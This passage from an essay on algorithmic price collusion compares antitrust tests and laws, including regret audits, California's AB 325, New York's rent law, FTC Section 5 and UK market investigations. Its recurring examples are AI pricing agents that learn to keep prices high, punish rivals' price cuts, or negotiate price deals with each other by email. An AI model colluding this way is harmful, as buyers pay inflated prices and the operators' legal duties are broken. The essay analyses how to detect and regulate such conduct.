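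Sethi cites two sets of evidence that such patterns occur. In the German petrol study, margins rose 29% when both local stations, and not just one, used the software. In American housing, researchers found higher rents and lower occupancy where more landlords used pricing software. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that such software cost renters $3.8 billion in 2023.

The pattern can appear without coordination, so Sethi's claim that it appears if and only if the service is coordinating prices is too strong. Suppose the hotels had been charging too little by mistake, and the software corrects each one separately. As some hotels raise their prices, it becomes profitable for the others to charge more too, so the average subscriber's price rises with the number of subscribers even though nobody is coordinating. Hotels may also subscribe because they expect demand to grow.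 The test can't be used if A and B both subscribed on their first day in business, because there is no earlier period to compare.

The test has an important advantage over the courts' focus on confidential data. Sethi describes how a service could coordinate prices without pooling any such data. It recommends a small increase to every subscriber at once, uses each firm's own sales to check whether profits have risen, and repeats this until further increases no longer raise profits. If Sethi is right, the RealPage settlement's restrictions on data may leave the main problem in place, because the software can still recommend rents meant to maximize the landlords' joint profit.

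### Measuring regret

The computer scientist Jason Hartline and co-authors have proposed auditing a seller's results instead of its code. The audit measures *regret*, the extra profit that the seller could have made by charging different prices if its rivals' prices had stayed the same. Persistently high regret suggests that the seller is passing up chances to undercut its rivals.

In the payoff table, A earns 6 when both prices are high and would have earned 9 by charging the low price, so its regret is 3 per period. When both prices are low, A earns 4 and would have earned 1 by charging more, so its regret is zero. An auditor would therefore flag the silent case without having to decide whether the agents communicated, intended anything or punished each other.

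A simple audit compares the seller's actual profit with what it would have earned from the best single price. A stricter version groups the periods by the price the seller charged and compares each group separately, so good results at one price can't offset bad results at another.

The audit also detects some high prices that involve no threats. In the earlier example of a learning program facing a lottery, A has almost no regret, because its price of about 1/2 is the best reply to B's random prices. B earns 1/8 but could have earned almost 1/2 by always charging slightly less than A, so its regret is about 3/8. The audit therefore identifies B, while the forced price cut would have cleared both sellers.

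B could object that this profit was never available, because A's program would soon have followed B's price down. That is true, but it is also true of A and B in the silent case. The audit works because it ignores how rivals would react. Turner thought a court could not order a seller to do the same, but Hartline's proposal makes such an order precise enough for a program to follow. The proposal does not explain why a seller should have to give up profit by acting as if its rivals won't respond, so its justification has to be the harm to buyers.

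Regret can also have innocent causes. A shop may keep its price steady because customers dislike frequent changes, and a new agent may not yet have learned what customers will pay. In Lee's markets, the firms' high regret might come more from a failure to keep learning than from a scheme to keep prices high. Auditors also have to estimate how much the seller would have sold at prices it never charged, which is hard if its price never changed. A seller could also make a high price look reasonable by overstating its costs. But because the audit uses real sales, an agent can't pass it just by behaving well in a simulation.

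### Presuming an agreement by statute

Lawmakers have mostly focused on shared software. California's AB 325 amended the Cartwright Act, the state's main antitrust law, from 1 January 2026. SCOCAblog's *The limits of competition regulation in an AI-driven market* explains that the law applies to a *common pricing algorithm*, meaning any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitor data to recommend, set or influence prices or other commercial terms. The law bans using or distributing one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it bans coercing others to adopt its recommendations. Buyers therefore still have to prove an agreement, except in claims of coercion.

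The law also makes it easier to start a lawsuit, because buyers no longer have to allege facts that exclude the possibility of independent conduct. This could help buyers in the message case, who can see the prices but not the messages. But a federal court hearing a claim under the California law would probably still apply *Twombly*.

The hotels might escape liability under AB 325 because the law requires proof of an agreement or coercion. SCOCAblog gives a less convincing reason, that the law does not reach software such as Cendyn's if the software doesn't pass confidential data between competitors. By the blog's own account, the law does not distinguish public from private data, so software that uses competitors' published prices could qualify as a common pricing algorithm.

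The original bill would have banned any pricing algorithm that several firms in the same market used to set or recommend prices, whatever data it relied on. Two rival shops that separately asked the same chatbot what to charge might have broken the law. Legislators removed this part. Of the six bills on algorithmic pricing in California's 2025 session, only the narrower AB 325 passed.

New York's law on rents, which took effect in December 2025, comes closer to treating the use of shared software as an agreement. It applies to landlords who knowingly or recklessly set rents or other lease terms on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function". Software does this if it collects prices, supply levels or lease information from two or more landlords, analyses the information and makes recommendations. RealPage has challenged the law in federal court and, Sethi reports,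 argues that it could apply even to landlords who use Microsoft Excel. An ordinary spreadsheet doesn't collect data from several landlords, but one that they all fill in might qualify.

The federal Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act would cover every industry. According to Schwartz, the 2024 version would presume an agreement when competitors share non-public, competitively sensitive data through a pricing algorithm, and would make firms disclose how they use such algorithms. That version lapsed when Congress ended its session, and its sponsor, Senator Amy Klobuchar, reintroduced the bill in 2025.

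None of these laws would change the result of the silent case, because A and B have separate agents that use only public prices. The federal bill might cover the message case if the agents exchanged confidential plans, but it is unclear whether an email between two agents counts as sharing data "through" a pricing algorithm. A presumption that applied to any price agreement negotiated by software would fit the message case better.

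### Doing without an agreement

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair methods of competition, whether or not firms have an agreement. But in *Ethyl* (1984), an appeals court ruled that if firms have not colluded or broken another antitrust law, the FTC must show some sign of oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent legitimate business reason.

The FTC has used Section 5 against Amazon's pricing program, Project Nessie. According to the complaint, the program predicted whether other online shops would follow a price increase, raised Amazon's price if they were likely to, and reversed the increase if they didn't. The FTC says Nessie earned Amazon more than $1 billion and that Amazon switched it off at least eight times, including when regulators were paying closer attention. In September 2024 a judge allowed the claim to proceed.

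That evidence of purpose would be missing in the silent case, since A only told its agent to maximise profit. The FTC could instead argue that punishing a rival has no legitimate business reason, but it would first have to show that the agent was punishing B and not just matching its price. The message case is easier because the FTC has treated an invitation to collude as a violation of Section 5. The proposal from A's agent could therefore be unlawful even if B's agent had refused it, as long as the FTC could attribute the proposal to A.

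How far the FTC will use this power depends partly on who runs it. Its 2015 guidelines largely tied Section 5 to the Sherman Act's standards. The FTC withdrew them in 2021 and adopted a broader policy in 2022, under which strong evidence of harm can make up for weaker evidence of unfair conduct. In January 2026, Schwartz expected the FTC's new leadership to take a narrower view, although it had not withdrawn the 2022 policy. Sethi objects to relying on Section 5 because buyers can't sue under it, and private plaintiffs started most of the American cases on pricing algorithms.

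Britain's market investigations avoid the question of agreement more completely. The CMA has to show that some feature of a market prevents, restricts or distorts competition, and it can then change how firms behave or make them sell parts of their business. Such an investigation would cover all three cases. But it usually takes well over a year, and it doesn't fine firms for past conduct or compensate buyers.

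The CMA would also have to find a remedy that works. It could make sellers keep each price for longer, so that undercutting would bring a larger gain before the rival could respond. But in the payoff table, high prices survive unless the discount factor from one price change to the next is below 0.6. At an interest rate of 10% a year, sellers would have to keep each price for more than five years.

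| Approach | What somebody has to prove | Case 1 (silent) | Case 2 (message) | Case 3 (shared service) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sethi's tacit agreement | The software coordinates prices | Covered if the agents punish price cuts | Covered, with the messages as further evidence | Covered if prices rise with subscriptions |
| Harrington's ban | The program has a banned property | Covered if the agents punish price cuts | Depends on whether the ban includes messages | Depends on the list |
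| California's AB 325 | An agreement, or coercion to use shared software | Not covered | Covered only if the agents' deal counts as the firms' agreement | Covered if there is an agreement or coercion |
| New York's rent law | Knowing or reckless use of coordinating software | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered for landlords |
| Federal bill | Competitors shared private data through a pricing algorithm | Not covered | Unclear | Covered if the service pools private data |
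| Section 5 | An unfair method of competition | Doubtful without evidence of purpose | Probably covered if a court attributes the messages | Depends on purpose and effect |
| UK market investigation | A feature of the market harms competition | Covered | Covered | Covered |

### Programs that collude by accident

Schwartz thinks most of these proposals overlook a simpler kind of program. Amazon, Walmart and other online marketplaces let sellers copy a competitor's price with a few clicks. The seller chooses a competitor, decides whether to charge the same, slightly more or slightly less, and sets a minimum and maximum price. In 2015 sellers of about a third of Amazon's 1,600 best-selling products used programs like this. Schwartz calls them *gullible* because they follow a rival's price up without checking whether a lower price would earn more.

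Suppose that B's program instantly copies whatever A charges. A can no longer earn 9 by undercutting, because it now earns 4 at the low price and 6 at the high one. A's learning agent will quickly discover this and charge the high price, much as a monopolist would. B's owner may have chosen the setting to stay competitive, and A's agent only found the best price, so both firms can end up charging the high price without either intending to collude.

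Sethi would count B's rule as part of a tacit agreement, since under that theory, a firm's intent matters only as evidence of likely effects. Schwartz thinks antitrust law is the wrong tool for thousands of small sellers who accepted a marketplace's default. Restricting A's agent would not help much either, since any program that looks for profitable prices will learn to lead a rival that always follows.

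Schwartz instead proposes a duty to avoid unreasonably gullible programs, similar to proposals that would make software companies liable for products that are too easy to hack. A program would have to check in some real way whether it could earn more by lowering its price. The FTC would enforce the duty, probably under new legislation. It could also hold marketplaces responsible for the tools they provide, so one change by Amazon could improve the programs of many small sellers.

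However, a better program may learn to collude deliberately. If B's program starts checking for profitable cuts, it may undercut A, but it may also learn that cuts lead to retaliation. Schwartz expects sophisticated programs to find coordination difficult in real markets. The LLM experiments weaken that expectation, at least for markets with few sellers. A duty of care should therefore cover both the prices a program produces against realistic rivals and how easily those rivals can lead it.

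### The case for waiting

SCOCAblog argues that algorithmic coordination harms consumers, but concludes that waiting may be the most realistic option. The same program can help a firm undercut its rivals or follow them, depending on the market, and a broad ban would discourage both. Pricing tools are also changing quickly. Rules written for Q-learning programs in 2020 would not have covered agents that write emails, and a rule based on Claude Opus 5's record in Vending-Bench would have poorly described Opus 5.5 a few months later.

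The alternatives also have problems. SCOCAblog considers making firms liable if they knew, or should have known, that their algorithms facilitated collusion, but judges would need a way to decide what a firm should have known. California's law revision commission has proposed a specialised regulator for digital markets, modelled partly on the British system. The regulator could revise its tests more easily than a legislature could amend a statute, but it would have to choose between the same imperfect tests.

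Courts may also settle some of the uncertainty. The suit against the Atlantic City hotels could produce evidence about how shared pricing software works, and a first case about agents that negotiate by email would show whether existing law can deal with them. If judges attribute the emails to the firms and find an agreement, no new statute is needed for that kind of case.

Waiting does more harm in the silent case, because no current American lawsuit is likely to make that conduct unlawful, and buyers keep paying the higher price. Delay could also destroy the evidence that later cases would need. If a firm replaces its model every few months and keeps no logs, an expert has nothing to copy, test or audit. Lawmakers who are unsure how to define agreement could still require firms to keep each version of a pricing agent, its instructions and messages, and a record of its prices and sales. That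 requirement would do much less harm than a mistaken ban, and would make every proposed test easier to carry out.
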